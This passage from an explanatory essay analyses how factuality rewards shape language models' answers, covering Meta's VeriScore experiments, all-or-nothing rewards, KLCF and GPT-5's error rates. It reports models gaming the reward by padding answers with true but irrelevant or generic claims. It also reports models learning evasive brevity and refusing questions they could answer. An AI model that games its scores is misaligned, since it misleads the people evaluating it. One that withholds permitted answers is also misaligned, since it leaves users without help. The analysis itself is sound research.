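The last three rows are the most useful for studying assertiveness, since only λ differs between them. Raising λ from 0 to 0.01 and then to 0.1 increased the number of claims per answer from 39.8 to 45.6 and then 61.2, while precision stayed between 67% and 68%. The highest setting gave about 21 more claims per answer than the lowest, and about 15 of these were supported, a marginal precision of 71%. Similarly, the formula predicts that the claims that become worthwhile when λ rises from 0 to 0.1 have a chance of about 62% to 71% of being supported.

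A developer can thus change the number of claims by half, with almost no change in precision, by adjusting one number in the reward. The reader still sees more errors, since unsupported claims rose from 10.8 to 17.0 per answer, though this is fewer than the original Llama's 22.1. This model gave more supported claims and fewer unsupported ones than the model it was trained from, whereas OpenAI's o3 gave both more right answers and more wrong ones than o1.

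The effect of the smaller λ is less certain. At 0.01, going from 29 to 33 supported claims adds only about 0.001 to the reward, a twentieth of what correcting one claim adds. So weak an incentive probably doesn't account for all six extra claims. Chen and colleagues publish one result for each reward, so we don't know how much the totals vary between runs. The jump to 61 claims is much larger and fits the size of the incentive better.

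### Padding with true but irrelevant claims

The clearest example of padding comes from an early experiment in which Chen and colleagues asked the model who Leon Wildes was. The model identified him as an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and offered to explain immigration law instead, which it did with a long list of correct facts. VeriScore counted these facts as supported, so the answer scored well on both precision and detail even though it said almost nothing about Wildes.

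The formula explains why training would reinforce such an answer. If it contains 32 claims, all supported, its first term is 32/33, or 0.97. An honest attempt at his biography with 29 of 40 claims supported gets 0.71, or 0.81 if the judge prefers it. The padded answer still scores higher, even with μ at the value Chen and colleagues chose. In less extreme cases the two scores are closer and the judge's preference can determine which answer scores higher, which is probably why the judge helped overall.

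The padding returned when λ rose to 0.1. Supported claims increased from 29.0 to 44.2, which added about 0.04 to the detail term, while the win rate fell by almost 9 points. If the training judge's verdicts fell by the same amount, that would lower the reward by only about 0.009, far less than the extra claims added.

The results on Factory-Hard, the set of difficult questions checked by people, suggest that the main model still padded some of its answers. Its supported claims rose from 7.8 to 20.2 per answer, the largest relative increase of the six sets, and its precision rose from 22.2% to 54.8%. The model had no search tool and is unlikely to have learned that much about obscure subjects from 4,000 unrelated questions. Its win rate was 47.1%, the lowest of the six. Padding with general statements would explain all three figures, although better recall through reasoning could account for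 part of the rise.

Even the answer that Chen and colleagues chose to illustrate their method contains some filler. They asked about Bellevue Hospital in New York. The original Llama invented a founder, a deadly riot and a figure for annual emergency visits, and listed the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine as a psychiatrist there. The trained model left these out and added the hospital's street address. It also gave the founding year twice and wrote that Bellevue can handle emergencies and provides a range of services, which is true of almost any large hospital.

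Win rates measure relevance only indirectly. Amatya and colleagues checked the relevance of individual claims in their own, much shorter, training run with this reward. When asked for a biography of a humorist called Shaolin, the model gave facts about the Shaolin Temple in China and scored 0.84 on the first term of the reward. When asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, it described the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa and scored 0.67. When it did not recognise a particular garden designer, it described garden designers in general and scored 0.93. The judge term would have added nothing in all three cases.

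They also found that the average reward rose with the number of irrelevant supported claims in a biography. The reward therefore favors padding, but this does not show that their training caused it. Such claims appeared in 36% of the biographies from the model trained with this reward, and in 36% to about 46% of those from the methods that produce long answers. Padding was at least as common in models trained with other rewards, so the model may have padded its biographies before this short training run and continued to do so afterward.

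A second team found the same weakness after a fuller training run on different models. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) used VeriScore as the reward for two of Alibaba's reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B. (Tong Chen led this work, and Xilun Chen led the work at Meta.) On two sets of long-answer questions, the share of Qwen3-8B's claims that were wrong fell from 61.9% to 40.6%. But its score on AlpacaEval, in which a language model compares answers to everyday requests, also fell, from 54.7 to 42.2. Qwen3-4B improved almost as much on wrong claims and lost only about 3 points on AlpacaEval, so the damage varies even between closely related models.

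Chen, Asai and colleagues say that a model can exploit the score by adding correct facts unrelated to the question, or by replacing informative details with high-level statements that are trivially true. They also tried counting a claim as correct unless the evidence contradicted it, which should reduce the noise from failed searches. The model again raised its score by writing facts that were less relevant.

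A judge can't replace the factuality terms in the reward. When the 8-billion-parameter model was rewarded only for a judge's rating of overall quality, its share of wrong claims rose from 61.9% to 65.4%. This fits Meta's instruction to the judge to ignore factual accuracy. When the two are used together, VeriScore penalises errors and the judge's rating keeps the answer on the subject.

Padding can also raise a reward based on precision without removing any false claims. Jiang and colleagues took the supported claims from a set of biographies, made about half of them false, and merged them back into prose. They then added trivial or repetitive sentences written by models trained for that purpose. With enough of these sentences, the altered biographies scored higher on FActScore than the originals.

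### The supervised stage shortened the answers first

Reinforcement learning started from a Llama model that had already been through the supervised stage, so comparing the finished models with the original Llama measures the combined effect of both stages. The supervised stage alone raised precision from 45.0% to 55.9% and reduced supported claims from 23.5 to 17.5.

Chen and colleagues don't report how many unsupported claims this model made, but dividing its supported claims by its precision on each test set, as for the Qwen and DeepSeek models, gives a total of roughly 30 claims per answer. Imitating the most precise of ten answers therefore made the model much less assertive, probably because precise answers tend to leave out doubtful claims. GPT-4o still chose the model's answers on 51.0% of the questions, so the shorter answers did not seem less helpful.

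All five reinforcement learning runs then increased the number of claims. The precision-only run went from roughly 30 claims to 40.1, and its supported claims rose from 17.5 to 30.0. The finished model looks less assertive than the original Llama, but it is more assertive than the model that reinforcement learning started from. Chen and colleagues' plot of answer length during their training also shows a sharp increase early on, followed by a plateau. They suggest that the model first learned to give more detail and later refined its accuracy.

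### The warning about short answers

Chen and colleagues' published precision-only run ended with more supported claims than the original Llama and more claims in total than the supervised model. This fits poorly with their warning that a reward for precision alone leads to much shorter, less detailed answers, which they say they saw in their experiments. Others have repeated the warning, including *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026), which cites them for the view that such rewards favour short answers.

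The 1 in the denominator is part of the explanation. Under plain precision, an answer with one claim scores as well as an answer with fifty if every claim is correct. Under F/(T + 1), one correct claim scores 0.50, ten score 0.91 and fifty score 0.98, so the formula discourages extremely short answers. It can also favor a longer answer when precision favors a shorter one. If an answer has five claims that are each 95% likely to be right, adding ten that are each 85% likely to be right lowers the expected precision from 0.95 to 0.88 but raises the expected reward from 0.79 to 0.83.

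This effect is too weak to explain an increase from 30 claims to 40. If the supervised model had doubled its number of claims at the same precision, the first term would have risen by only about 0.01. A more plausible cause is that the model added safe claims. With 17.5 of about 30 claims supported, a new claim raises the first term if its chance of being supported is above 0.56, and general statements about the subject easily exceed that. The model can therefore raise its precision by adding general statements as well as by removing doubtful ones. The fall in win rate from 51.0% after the supervised stage to 43.5% after the precision-only run fits this explanation.

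A reward for precision can therefore shorten answers, if dropping doubtful claims is the easiest way to score higher, or lengthen them, if adding safe claims is easier. The starting length probably matters too, because the supervised model had already dropped many of its doubtful claims. Chen and colleagues could have tested this by running the precision-only reward directly on the original Llama, but they did not.

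### Learning from pairs of answers

The better evidence for the warning about brevity comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on a fixed set of better and worse answers. Chen and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of the 4,000 questions and paired two that differed as much as possible in precision. More precise answers tend to be shorter because they contain fewer false statements, so a model trained on such pairs can learn to prefer brevity. To prevent this, the researchers paired only answers whose lengths differed by at most about 10%, which left 3,700 pairs.

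DPO training from the supervised model reached 67.8% precision with 25.7 supported claims per answer, close to the main reinforcement learning model's 68.1% and 29.0. But DPO's win rate was 37.8%, compared with 54.4% for the main model. Chen and colleagues attribute this gap to both their reward and their use of fresh answers during training.

Most of that difference probably comes from the judge. The DPO pairs reflect precision alone, so the precision-only run, with a win rate of 43.5%, is a fairer comparison. On that comparison, training on fresh answers accounts for about 6 of the 17 points, and adding the judge to the reward accounts for the other 11. The run without a judge produced more supported claims than DPO, 30.0 against 25.7, so training on fresh answers may also have increased the number of supported claims.

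### One small model and automatic judges

The experiment covers only one model, with 8 billion parameters. Larger models can recall more facts and may need less padding. Language models wrote the questions, checked the claims and judged the answers. Chen and colleagues did no human evaluation because of the cost. VeriScore can also return different lists of claims for the same answer, so the difference between 39.8 and 40.1 claims is not meaningful. This variation is much less likely to explain an increase of 21 claims, averaged over six sets of questions.

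Using the same kind of score for training and testing is a more serious problem. If the model learned to write claims that are easy for VeriScore to confirm, the final test would count this as better factuality. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the risk and note that they used different models to compute the score in training and in testing. That guards against the biases of one model, but a claim that is easy to confirm through a web search is easy for both models to confirm. Having people evaluate the five models, or using a score that discards irrelevant claims, would show how much of the gain remains.

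Amatya and colleagues independently tried to replicate Chen and colleagues' result, using about a tenth of the published training and updating a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. Precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 points on AlpacaFact, compared with about 21 and 20 points in the original paper. The number of supported claims fell slightly on both sets, whereas the original paper reported increases. The average reward barely changed during training, rising from 0.704 to 0.718.

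Their figures for the separate stages show that reinforcement learning didn't change the number of claims, which stayed at about 25 per answer on both sets. Including the judge in the reward made no measurable difference either. They had predicted a small gain before they ran the evaluation, and they say the result shows the limits of a tenth of the training, not of the method. The only evidence for the full result, with more supported claims and far fewer unsupported ones, still comes from Meta's own runs.

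## Rewards that make models say less

In Meta's experiment, all five factuality rewards made answers longer than they were after the supervised stage. Other teams have trained models that make fewer claims. In some cases the reward unintentionally favored short answers, and in others the researchers set out to remove doubtful claims.

### Why an all-or-nothing reward favours short answers

Meta's reward gave partial credit to an answer with a few errors. An all-or-nothing reward is 1 if a checker finds no errors in the answer and 0 otherwise. If each claim is independently 95% likely to be right, an answer with T claims gets a reward of 1 with probability 0.95^T.

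| Claims in the answer | Chance of no error, claims 95% reliable | Chance of no error, claims 99% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 40 | 13% | 67% |

Adding a claim that has probability p of being right multiplies the chance of earning the reward by p. Any uncertain claim therefore lowers the expected reward, so the break-even confidence for every claim is 100%. Under Meta's formula, the break-even confidence was about 71% for an answer with 29 of 40 claims supported. An answer with no claims can't contain an error, so it earns the full reward.

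One mistake in a biography often leads to others, so real errors cluster in some answers. As a result, more long answers are error-free than if errors were independent. This weakens the pressure towards brevity but does not remove it.

### Evasive brevity

*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a reward of this kind to train two small reasoning models, Xiaomi's MiMo-7B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. A language model split each long answer into claims and checked them against a set of documents. The answer earned 1 only if the documents supported every claim. It lost up to 0.2 for formatting errors and up to another 0.2 for giving little detail.

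They report that the models commonly learned to avoid errors by giving very brief or uninformative answers. The deduction for such answers was probably too small to prevent this. Suppose a 10-claim answer loses the full 0.2 and a 40-claim answer loses nothing. If each claim has a 95% chance of being correct, the short answer gets an average reward of 0.40 and the long one gets 0.13.

The table shows claims per answer before and after training. In Facts Grounding, the model answers questions about a document it can read, while in the other two tests it relies on memory. The numbers of right and wrong claims are calculated from the published totals and percentages.

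| Model and test | Claims | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo, Facts Grounding | 14.2 → 5.4 | 12.1 → 5.1 | 2.1 → 0.3 |
| MiMo, LongFact | 23.3 → 15.9 | 19.7 → 14.5 | 3.6 → 1.4 |
| MiMo, biographies | 19.7 → 11.3 | 3.8 → 3.1 | 15.9 → 8.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, Facts Grounding | 8.5 → 4.2 | 7.1 → 3.9 | 1.4 → 0.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, LongFact | 22.6 → 14.7 | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, biographies | 16.6 → 8.0 | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 |

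On Facts Grounding and LongFact, between 71% and 80% of the net reduction in claims consisted of correct ones. The models were already accurate there, so the reward made their answers needlessly short. The same reward was useful on the biographies, where most claims had been wrong. MiMo lost about eleven wrong claims for every correct one, and Qwen3-4B gained correct claims.

Some of the reduction on biographies comes from refusals. Human readers found that the trained Qwen3-4B refused about 30% of the biography questions and MiMo about 20%. A refusal counts as correct in Wang and colleagues' strictest score, the share of answers with no false claim. Qwen3-4B's score on biographies rose from 5% to 44%, and refusals could account for about 30 of those 39 points.

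Wang and colleagues also tried rewarding models for the share of their claims that were supported, rather than requiring every claim to be supported. The models' claims became slightly more accurate, but the share of error-free answers hardly changed. Each of the two memory tests had only 100 questions, so small differences between versions mean little.

### Two attempts to restore detail

Wang and colleagues tried two more rewards as remedies. For the first, a judge compared each new answer with an answer from the model before reinforcement learning, and gave a reward of 1 if the new answer contained more information. The researchers told the judge to ignore accuracy. The second reward was the number of claims in the new answer divided by the number in the original model's answer, capped at 1.

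The claim ratio made answers longer, mostly late in training, but gave the lowest accuracy on all three tests. The judge kept accuracy more stable but did not raise the number of claims by much. Wang and colleagues suggest that the original answers contained so many false statements that the judge consistently chose the shorter, more accurate ones. If so, the judge did not ignore accuracy as instructed, and its verdicts did little to reward the model for saying more.

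The claim ratio counts both true and false claims, whereas the detail term in Meta's reward counts only supported ones. The ratio is a particularly poor match for an all-or-nothing reward, because once an answer contains one error, further errors don't lower that reward, but each additional claim still raises the ratio. When the model is almost sure to make a mistake somewhere, its best strategy is to write as many claims as the original model did, true or false.

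### A small reward for refusing

For short questions, Wang and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer, and deducted 0.2 for a reply in the wrong format. A guess therefore earns more on average than a refusal if it has more than a 10% chance of being right. Even with this very low threshold, both models became much less willing to answer. The table shows results before and after training, and the last two columns are calculated from the others.

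| Model and test | Right | Wrong | Attempt rate | Correct among attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo, SimpleQA | 1.9% → 2.2% | 51.1% → 14.2% | 53% → 16% | 4% → 13% |
| Qwen3-4B, SimpleQA | 2.7% → 1.8% | 70.6% → 13.0% | 73% → 15% | 4% → 12% |
| MiMo, TriviaQA | 36.5% → 45.9% | 61.5% → 27.9% | 98% → 74% | 37% → 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, TriviaQA | 33.7% → 45.4% | 65.9% → 28.9% | 100% → 74% | 34% → 61% |

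On SimpleQA, only about 4% of the answers had been right, so even a 10% bar ruled out most of them. The models were right on 12% or 13% of the questions they still answered. That average is barely above the bar, so some of these answers probably had less than a 10% chance of being right, and the models would have scored higher by refusing to give them.

The models learned to refuse much faster than they learned to answer correctly. MiMo's rate of wrong answers on TriviaQA fell steeply in the first 40 training steps and then levelled off. Its accuracy rose only after that. Stopping training early would therefore give most of the increase in caution but little of the improvement in accuracy.

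The caution also depended on the prompt. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues told the model in half of the training prompts to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When they left this instruction out of the test prompts, the model recognised none of the unanswerable questions. It had learned to abstain when instructed, without a lasting change in its assertiveness. They recommend that developers put the instruction in the system prompt, the text that a model receives before each conversation.

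### Holding the model close to its starting point

Chen, Asai and colleagues chose an all-or-nothing reward, which they call a binary retrieval-augmented reward, because they expected it to be harder for models to exploit than a graded one. Before training, they searched the web for pages relevant to each question and stored them. During training, a program selects the eight most relevant passages for each answer, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether the answer contradicts them. The reward is 1 if it finds no contradictions and 0 otherwise.

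This checker reads the whole answer at once instead of splitting it into claims, which makes it two to four times as fast as VeriScore. It is also more lenient than Wang and colleagues' checker, because a claim passes if the passages contain nothing about it. Search results rarely contradict a claim outright, as Song and colleagues found, so the checker could fail to penalize many false claims about obscure subjects.

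The reward still cut the number of claims sharply. Qwen3-8B's biographies went from 30.0 claims to 13.6. Wrong claims fell from about 21 to 5, while correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. On everyday requests from AlpacaEval, the trained model's answers were shorter, but the judge preferred them to the reference answers about as often as before (59.3% against 59.4%). With a length adjustment, the score fell slightly, from 54.7 to 53.9, whereas training the same model on VeriScore had lowered it to 42.2.

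For short questions, the reward is 1 for either a correct answer or "I don't know". The break-even confidence is therefore 100%, and a model that maximized the reward would decline every question. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, Qwen3-8B declined only 55% and got 40% of the rest right, up from 22%. Wrong answers fell by 44 percentage points and right ones by about 2. On GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, wrong answers fell by 22 points and right ones by about 5. When asked for a best guess on every question, the model was as accurate as before training or slightly more so, which means training had not erased the answers it withheld.

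#### The drift penalty

The trained model kept answering partly because the training objective subtracts a penalty for drifting from the original model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the two models' probabilities differ, multiplied by a weight β. In theory, the model that does best under this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to

(original probability) × exp(reward/β).

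When every error-free answer gets a reward of 1, training multiplies all their probabilities by the same factor. Long and short correct answers therefore keep the same relative odds, while answers with errors become rare. Chen, Asai and colleagues give a theoretical result to this effect in the 2026 conference version of the paper. A graded reward multiplies each answer's probability by a different factor, so it also changes the relative odds of error-free answers, and the model may drift towards fewer or more generic claims.

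A drift penalty prevents the model from collapsing into one-line replies, but even an ideal one doesn't keep answers at their original length. Suppose the original model writes 10 claims half the time and 40 the other half, for an average of 25, and each claim is 95% likely to be right. Then 60% of the short answers are error-free, compared with 13% of the long ones, so 82% of the error-free answers are short. A model that produces only error-free answers, in their original proportions, would average about 15 claims.

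In practice, the penalty weight β has to be large enough to keep answers from becoming too short. Chen, Asai and colleagues found that with β at 0.001, the model earned its reward by giving very short, uninformative answers and did worse on AlpacaEval. Raising β to 0.003 prevented this. The formula doesn't explain the difference, since under the formula both values are small enough to make answers with errors almost impossible. The difference probably arises because short answers beat their group's average early in training and the weaker penalty does too little to pull the model back.

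The paper's settings complicate this result because they list a weight of 0.001 for the main Qwen3-8B model, whose answers remained useful, and 0.003 for the smaller Qwen3-4B. The test of different weights may have used the smaller model. If so, the right weight depends on the model.

Chen, Asai and colleagues also stopped training when a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any test of general ability. This rule partly explains why the model stayed useful, since it would have ended training if answers had collapsed to very short ones. The VeriScore-trained model lost far more than 10% on AlpacaEval, so the rule either did not apply to it or took effect too late. The two rewards are therefore harder to compare than they appear.

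Wang and colleagues removed the KL penalty, which may be one reason their models discarded so many true claims. Comparing the two studies can't test this, because they also used different models, questions and checkers. Wang and colleagues' checker required positive support for every claim.

### Choosing which claims to keep

*Only Say What You Know* describes calibration-aware generation, a method that trains reasoning models to make fewer claims without using a reward. The model learns to label each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable and to base its answer on the reliable steps. It can still consider doubtful facts while it reasons, as long as it leaves them out of the answer.

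The researchers built the training examples from about 5,000 questions on a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The model first reasoned and answered as usual. VeriScore measured the share of supported claims in each reasoning step, and steps above a threshold were labelled "reliable". GPT-5 then rewrote the answer to remove or soften anything that came from unreliable steps, with instructions to add nothing new. In a sample of 1,000 answers, this raised the average factuality score from 68% to 80%. The model then learned to imitate the labelled reasoning and the rewritten answer.

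Smaller models went through a second stage of training, distillation on their own output. They wrote labelled answers, and a larger model already trained in the same way guided their choice of each word. The larger model did not score the facts in the answers.

The threshold sets how cautious the answers are, much as the break-even confidence does in a closed-book test. The researchers tried thresholds from 0.2 to 0.6 and got the best combination of precision and recall at 0.4 to 0.5. Under the break-even rule, a threshold of 0.4 suits a reader whom a false claim harms two thirds as much as a true claim helps.

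They also changed some "unreliable" labels to "reliable" in the middle of generation, which made the answers longer. The opposite change made them shorter. Because the reasoning steps were the same and only the labels differed, this is direct evidence that the model's stated confidence controls the length of its answer. Few of the other methods offer such visible control over assertiveness.

#### The comparison with reinforcement learning

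The researchers compared their method with their own runs of the two reinforcement learning rewards, Meta's VeriScore reward and the binary reward. The table shows averages over five sets of long-answer questions. Recall means recall at K, where K is the median number of supported claims.

| Training | Qwen3-8B precision | Qwen3-8B recall | Llama-3.1-8B precision | Llama-3.1-8B recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
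| None | 60.2% | 79.4% | 62.9% | 67.7% |
| VeriScore reward | 60.3% | 78.0% | 63.0% | 80.6% |
| Binary reward | 62.7% | 76.2% | 62.6% | 81.0% |
| Labelled reasoning | 70.8% | 73.1% | 70.4% | 79.0% |
| Labelled reasoning, second stage | 69.7% | 76.8% | – | – |

Labelled reasoning gave the highest precision and combined score for both models. With the second stage, Qwen3-8B scored 70.6, compared with 65.2 with the VeriScore reward and 65.8 with the binary reward. Llama scored 71.8 with labelled reasoning, compared with 68.0 and 68.1 with those two rewards. A cruder method that trained Qwen3-8B to abstain on whole questions scored only 30.2, because a refused question scores zero.

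But the reinforcement learning runs look weak. On biographies, training with the binary reward left Qwen3-8B's precision at about 30%, whereas Chen, Asai and colleagues reported that the share of wrong claims fell from 76% to 46% with the same model and the same kind of question. The two papers use different checkers and training questions, but these differences probably don't explain the whole gap. The result is good evidence that labelled reasoning improves precision, but much weaker evidence that it beats fully trained reinforcement learning.

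For Llama, both rewards raised recall by about 13 points while precision stayed the same, so they must have increased the total number of claims. The all-or-nothing binary reward therefore doesn't always shorten answers. It doesn't penalize claims that the passages don't contradict, so a model can say more without losing reward.

Labelled reasoning shortened answers more than the recall figures suggest. For the three Qwen3 models, *Only Say What You Know* reports that answers became 56% to 63% shorter, while the reasoning before them shrank by 3% to 13%. After both stages, Qwen3-8B's answers were almost two thirds shorter, but its recall fell by fewer than 3 points. The lost text may have been mostly filler and errors. But recall doesn't count supported claims beyond K, so the model could also have dropped many true claims without lowering its score. Raw counts of supported and unsupported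 claims would show whether it did.

In one test on Qwen3-14B, the researchers removed each half of the method in turn. The full method scored 73.1, compared with 67.5 for the original model. Rewritten answers without the labels scored 69.7, and the original answers with labels scored 68.0. Most of the gain depends on combining the two. The whole effect comes from imitation, as did the shortening of Llama's answers in Meta's supervised stage.

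### Paying for coverage as well as truth

A reward can also discourage brevity by specifying what an answer should contain. The medical checklists that Mahmoud and colleagues studied did this, but they gave almost all their weight to content, and the trained model made more errors. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe KLCF, a method that pairs a checklist with a score for truthfulness.

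The checklist for each question comes from the original model's own answers. The model writes eight answers, and a program extracts their claims and checks them against Wikipedia. The supported claims, without duplicates and minor details, form the checklist, which averages about 11 items. The checked claims are also used to train a second model that estimates whether a claim is true without searching. It classifies about 83% of claims correctly on a balanced test.

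The main part of the reward is

κ · (share of checklist items covered) + γ · (accuracy on the items attempted) + μ · (average truthfulness of all claims).

The three weights add up to 1, and the best version used ¼, ¼ and ½. Smaller terms reward general quality and the right format, and penalise answers longer than 850 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

With these weights, covering one of 11 items adds about 0.023 to the first term. If the claim's truthfulness score is 0.2 below the average of an answer with 30 other claims, including it lowers the third term by only about 0.003. The reward therefore favors including facts on the list even when they are slightly uncertain. A claim outside the list raises the reward only if its truthfulness score is above the answer's average, much as in Meta's precision term.

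The checklist comes from the model's own verified claims, so it should be shorter for subjects the model knows little about. The model can then earn full credit for coverage with a short answer. A fixed target for the number of claims would push the model to invent facts about obscure people.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B with different weights. The table gives results for LongWiki (questions based on Wikipedia articles) with K = 32 and for LongFact with K = 64. The win rate is how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

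| Reward | LongWiki precision | LongWiki recall | LongFact precision | LongFact recall | LongFact win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 61.4% | – |
| Checklist only | 42.4% | 67.8% | 67.2% | 72.9% | 95.0% |
| Truthfulness only | 72.4% | 36.9% | 79.3% | 63.3% | 36.8% |
| Both | 55.2% | 68.1% | 70.4% | 77.6% | 94.6% |

With truthfulness as the only factual reward, recall on LongWiki fell from 66% to 37% as the model gave shorter answers, the same effect Wang and colleagues saw. The checklist alone raised recall but slightly lowered precision. Combining the truthfulness reward with the checklist improved both measures on both tests, though precision was well below what truthfulness alone achieved.

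Multiplying recall by K and dividing by precision gives a rough estimate of the number of claims. On LongWiki, the combined reward reduced the total from about 49 claims per answer to about 40, while the number of supported claims rose slightly. On LongFact, where the model was already more accurate, the total rose from about 57 to about 70. These estimates are probably low because recall is capped, but the reward seems to have removed claims where the model was often wrong and added them where it was usually right. Neither Wang and colleagues' reward nor a plain count of claims is designed to do this.

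Rewarding a plain count of claims can still work when each error lowers the score. In a separate comparison, Li and colleagues started from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. A reward based on FActScore, which measures precision, left the model's recall on LongFact at about 41%. Adding a reward for the number of claims raised recall to 65% and lowered precision only from 78.0% to 75.7%. KLCF reached 67% recall and 78.3% precision, so the checklist gave a modest further improvement. Adding the count worked much better than the claim ratio did for Wang and colleagues, perhaps because a graded score falls with every false claim, while an all-or-nothing score falls only with the first.

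Padding is harder to rule out. A true but general statement can raise the average truthfulness score, and the length penalty doesn't apply until an answer passes 850 tokens. Total response length settled at around 700 tokens, which left room for such statements. The checklist reduces the incentive to pad by offering more reward for relevant facts, but the formula doesn't deduct points for irrelevant ones.

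The combined reward avoids the most extreme brevity, but the win rates don't show whether it also avoids padding. GPT-4.1 judged the answers on factuality and comprehensiveness, and it seems to favour longer ones. On Factory-Hard, it preferred the checklist-only model's answers 82% of the time, even though they were less precise than the original model's. It preferred the truthfulness-only model's answers, the most precise of all, only 15% of the time. Showing that the combined reward avoids padding would require a count that leaves out irrelevant claims, like the one Amatya and colleagues used.

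## GPT-5, where wrong claims fell much more than right ones

The studies of checklists and all-or-nothing rewards used small models and described their training in full. OpenAI has said much less about how it trained GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. But it did publish the number of correct claims per answer on prompts like those of real users, a figure rarely available for commercial models. Readers can use it to estimate how much of the drop in errors came from making fewer claims and how much from being right more often.

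According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), GPT-5 combines a fast model, gpt-5-main, with a reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, and a router that picks one of them for each message. The fast model succeeded GPT-4o, and the reasoning model succeeded o3, which gave more right answers and more wrong ones than o1 on PersonQA.

### Three figures for each model

OpenAI ran all four models on prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing on. The first three columns of figures below come from OpenAI's chart, and the last two are calculations from it, not OpenAI's own results. A claim counts as wrong if it contains a major or minor error. Dividing the number of correct claims by the share that are correct gives the total number of claims.

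| Model | Claims that are wrong | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer | Wrong claims per answer | Total claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 1.12 | 8.8 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 0.34 | 7.5 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 1.01 | 7.8 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 0.63 | 6.5 |

Wrong claims per answer fell by 70% from o3 to gpt-5-thinking, while right ones fell by about 6%. From GPT-4o to gpt-5-main, wrong claims fell by 38% and right ones by 13%.

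OpenAI reported these improvements as 65% and 26% reductions in hallucination rate. Those percentages compare the share of claims that are wrong, so they leave out the effect of shorter answers. The number of false claims a user sees fell by more, especially for gpt-5-main.

### Splitting the fall in two

The number of wrong claims in an answer is the total number of claims, T, multiplied by the share that are wrong, h. When a model changes from T₁ and h₁ to T₂ and h₂, the fall in wrong claims is

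(T₁ − T₂) · h₁ + T₂ · (h₁ − h₂).

The first part is the fall in wrong claims that would have happened if the new model had made fewer claims but kept the old model's precision. The second is the further fall due to its higher precision.

o3 made 8.8 claims per answer, and 12.7% of them were wrong. At the same error rate, gpt-5-thinking's 7.5 claims would include 0.96 wrong ones, down from 1.12. In fact they included 0.34. Saying less therefore accounts for 0.16 of the total fall of 0.78, and precision for the other 0.62, or about four fifths.

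The split depends on the order of the two steps. If precision changes first, o3's 8.8 claims would include 0.40 wrong ones at the new error rate, and cutting the claims to 7.5 would remove only another 0.06. The table gives the split for both orders.

| Change | Order | Due to fewer claims | Due to higher precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 to gpt-5-thinking | Volume first | 21% | 79% |
| o3 to gpt-5-thinking | Precision first | 7% | 93% |
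| GPT-4o to gpt-5-main | Volume first | 43% | 57% |
| GPT-4o to gpt-5-main | Precision first | 32% | 68% |

Neither order is more correct than the other. In both, precision explains most of the improvement, but saying less matters much more for gpt-5-main.

These are estimates from rounded averages. Rounding moves the 21% by a point or two and the 43% by about three. The error could be larger if OpenAI averaged precision over answers, as Chen and colleagues did.

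### Higher precision without more knowledge

The split calculates the effect of making fewer claims as if the dropped claims were of average accuracy, but a careful model would drop its most doubtful ones. Doing that both lowers the number of claims and raises precision, and the formula counts most of the benefit under precision.

gpt-5-thinking's figures are consistent with a model that knows nothing o3 didn't. They are what would remain if o3 deleted 1.28 claims from its average answer, 0.78 of them wrong and 0.50 right. Only 39% of the deleted claims would be correct, compared with 87% of o3's claims overall. The two models' actual answers surely differ in many more ways, but the averages can't rule out that the whole improvement came from better choices about what to leave out.

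gpt-5-main also averaged 1.28 fewer claims per answer than its predecessor, GPT-4o, but correct claims made up 70% of that net reduction. If each correct claim adds one point and each wrong claim subtracts one, gpt-5-main's average answer scores 5.3 and GPT-4o's scores 5.8. gpt-5-main scores higher only if the penalty for a wrong claim is more than about 2.4 points, whereas gpt-5-thinking scores higher than o3 if the penalty is more than about 0.6. This scoring treats every correct claim as equally useful, though some of those that gpt-5-main left out may have been filler.

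OpenAI's tests without web access also suggest that gpt-5-thinking is better at choosing which questions to answer. On SimpleQA, it answered 55% of the questions correctly and 40% incorrectly, compared with 54% and 46% for a more recent version of o3 than the one in the April card. The share of questions attempted fell from 100% to 95%, and almost all of the change was in wrong answers. gpt-5-thinking seems to know only slightly more of these facts than o3.

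The gap was much wider on long answers. OpenAI used prompts from LongFact and from FActScore's set of biographies. o3 listed the factual claims in each answer that were relevant to the prompt, and other copies of o3 checked them on the web in batches of ten, marking each true, false or unsure. OpenAI reports that gpt-5-thinking made over five times fewer factual errors than o3, with and without browsing. With browsing, 0.8% of gpt-5-thinking's claims about people and places on LongFact were wrong, compared with 5.1% for o3, according to Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 hallucinates less than previous models do*.

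A model can choose which facts to include in a long answer but not which fact a quiz question asks for, so a model that has learned to choose safer facts can make far fewer errors in long answers and barely improve on a quiz. The comparison isn't conclusive, because OpenAI chose hard questions for SimpleQA and LongFact's subjects may be better documented. OpenAI also describes only error rates for the long-answer tests, so it is unclear whether gpt-5-thinking made fewer claims in them.

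### Why shorter answers are more often free of errors

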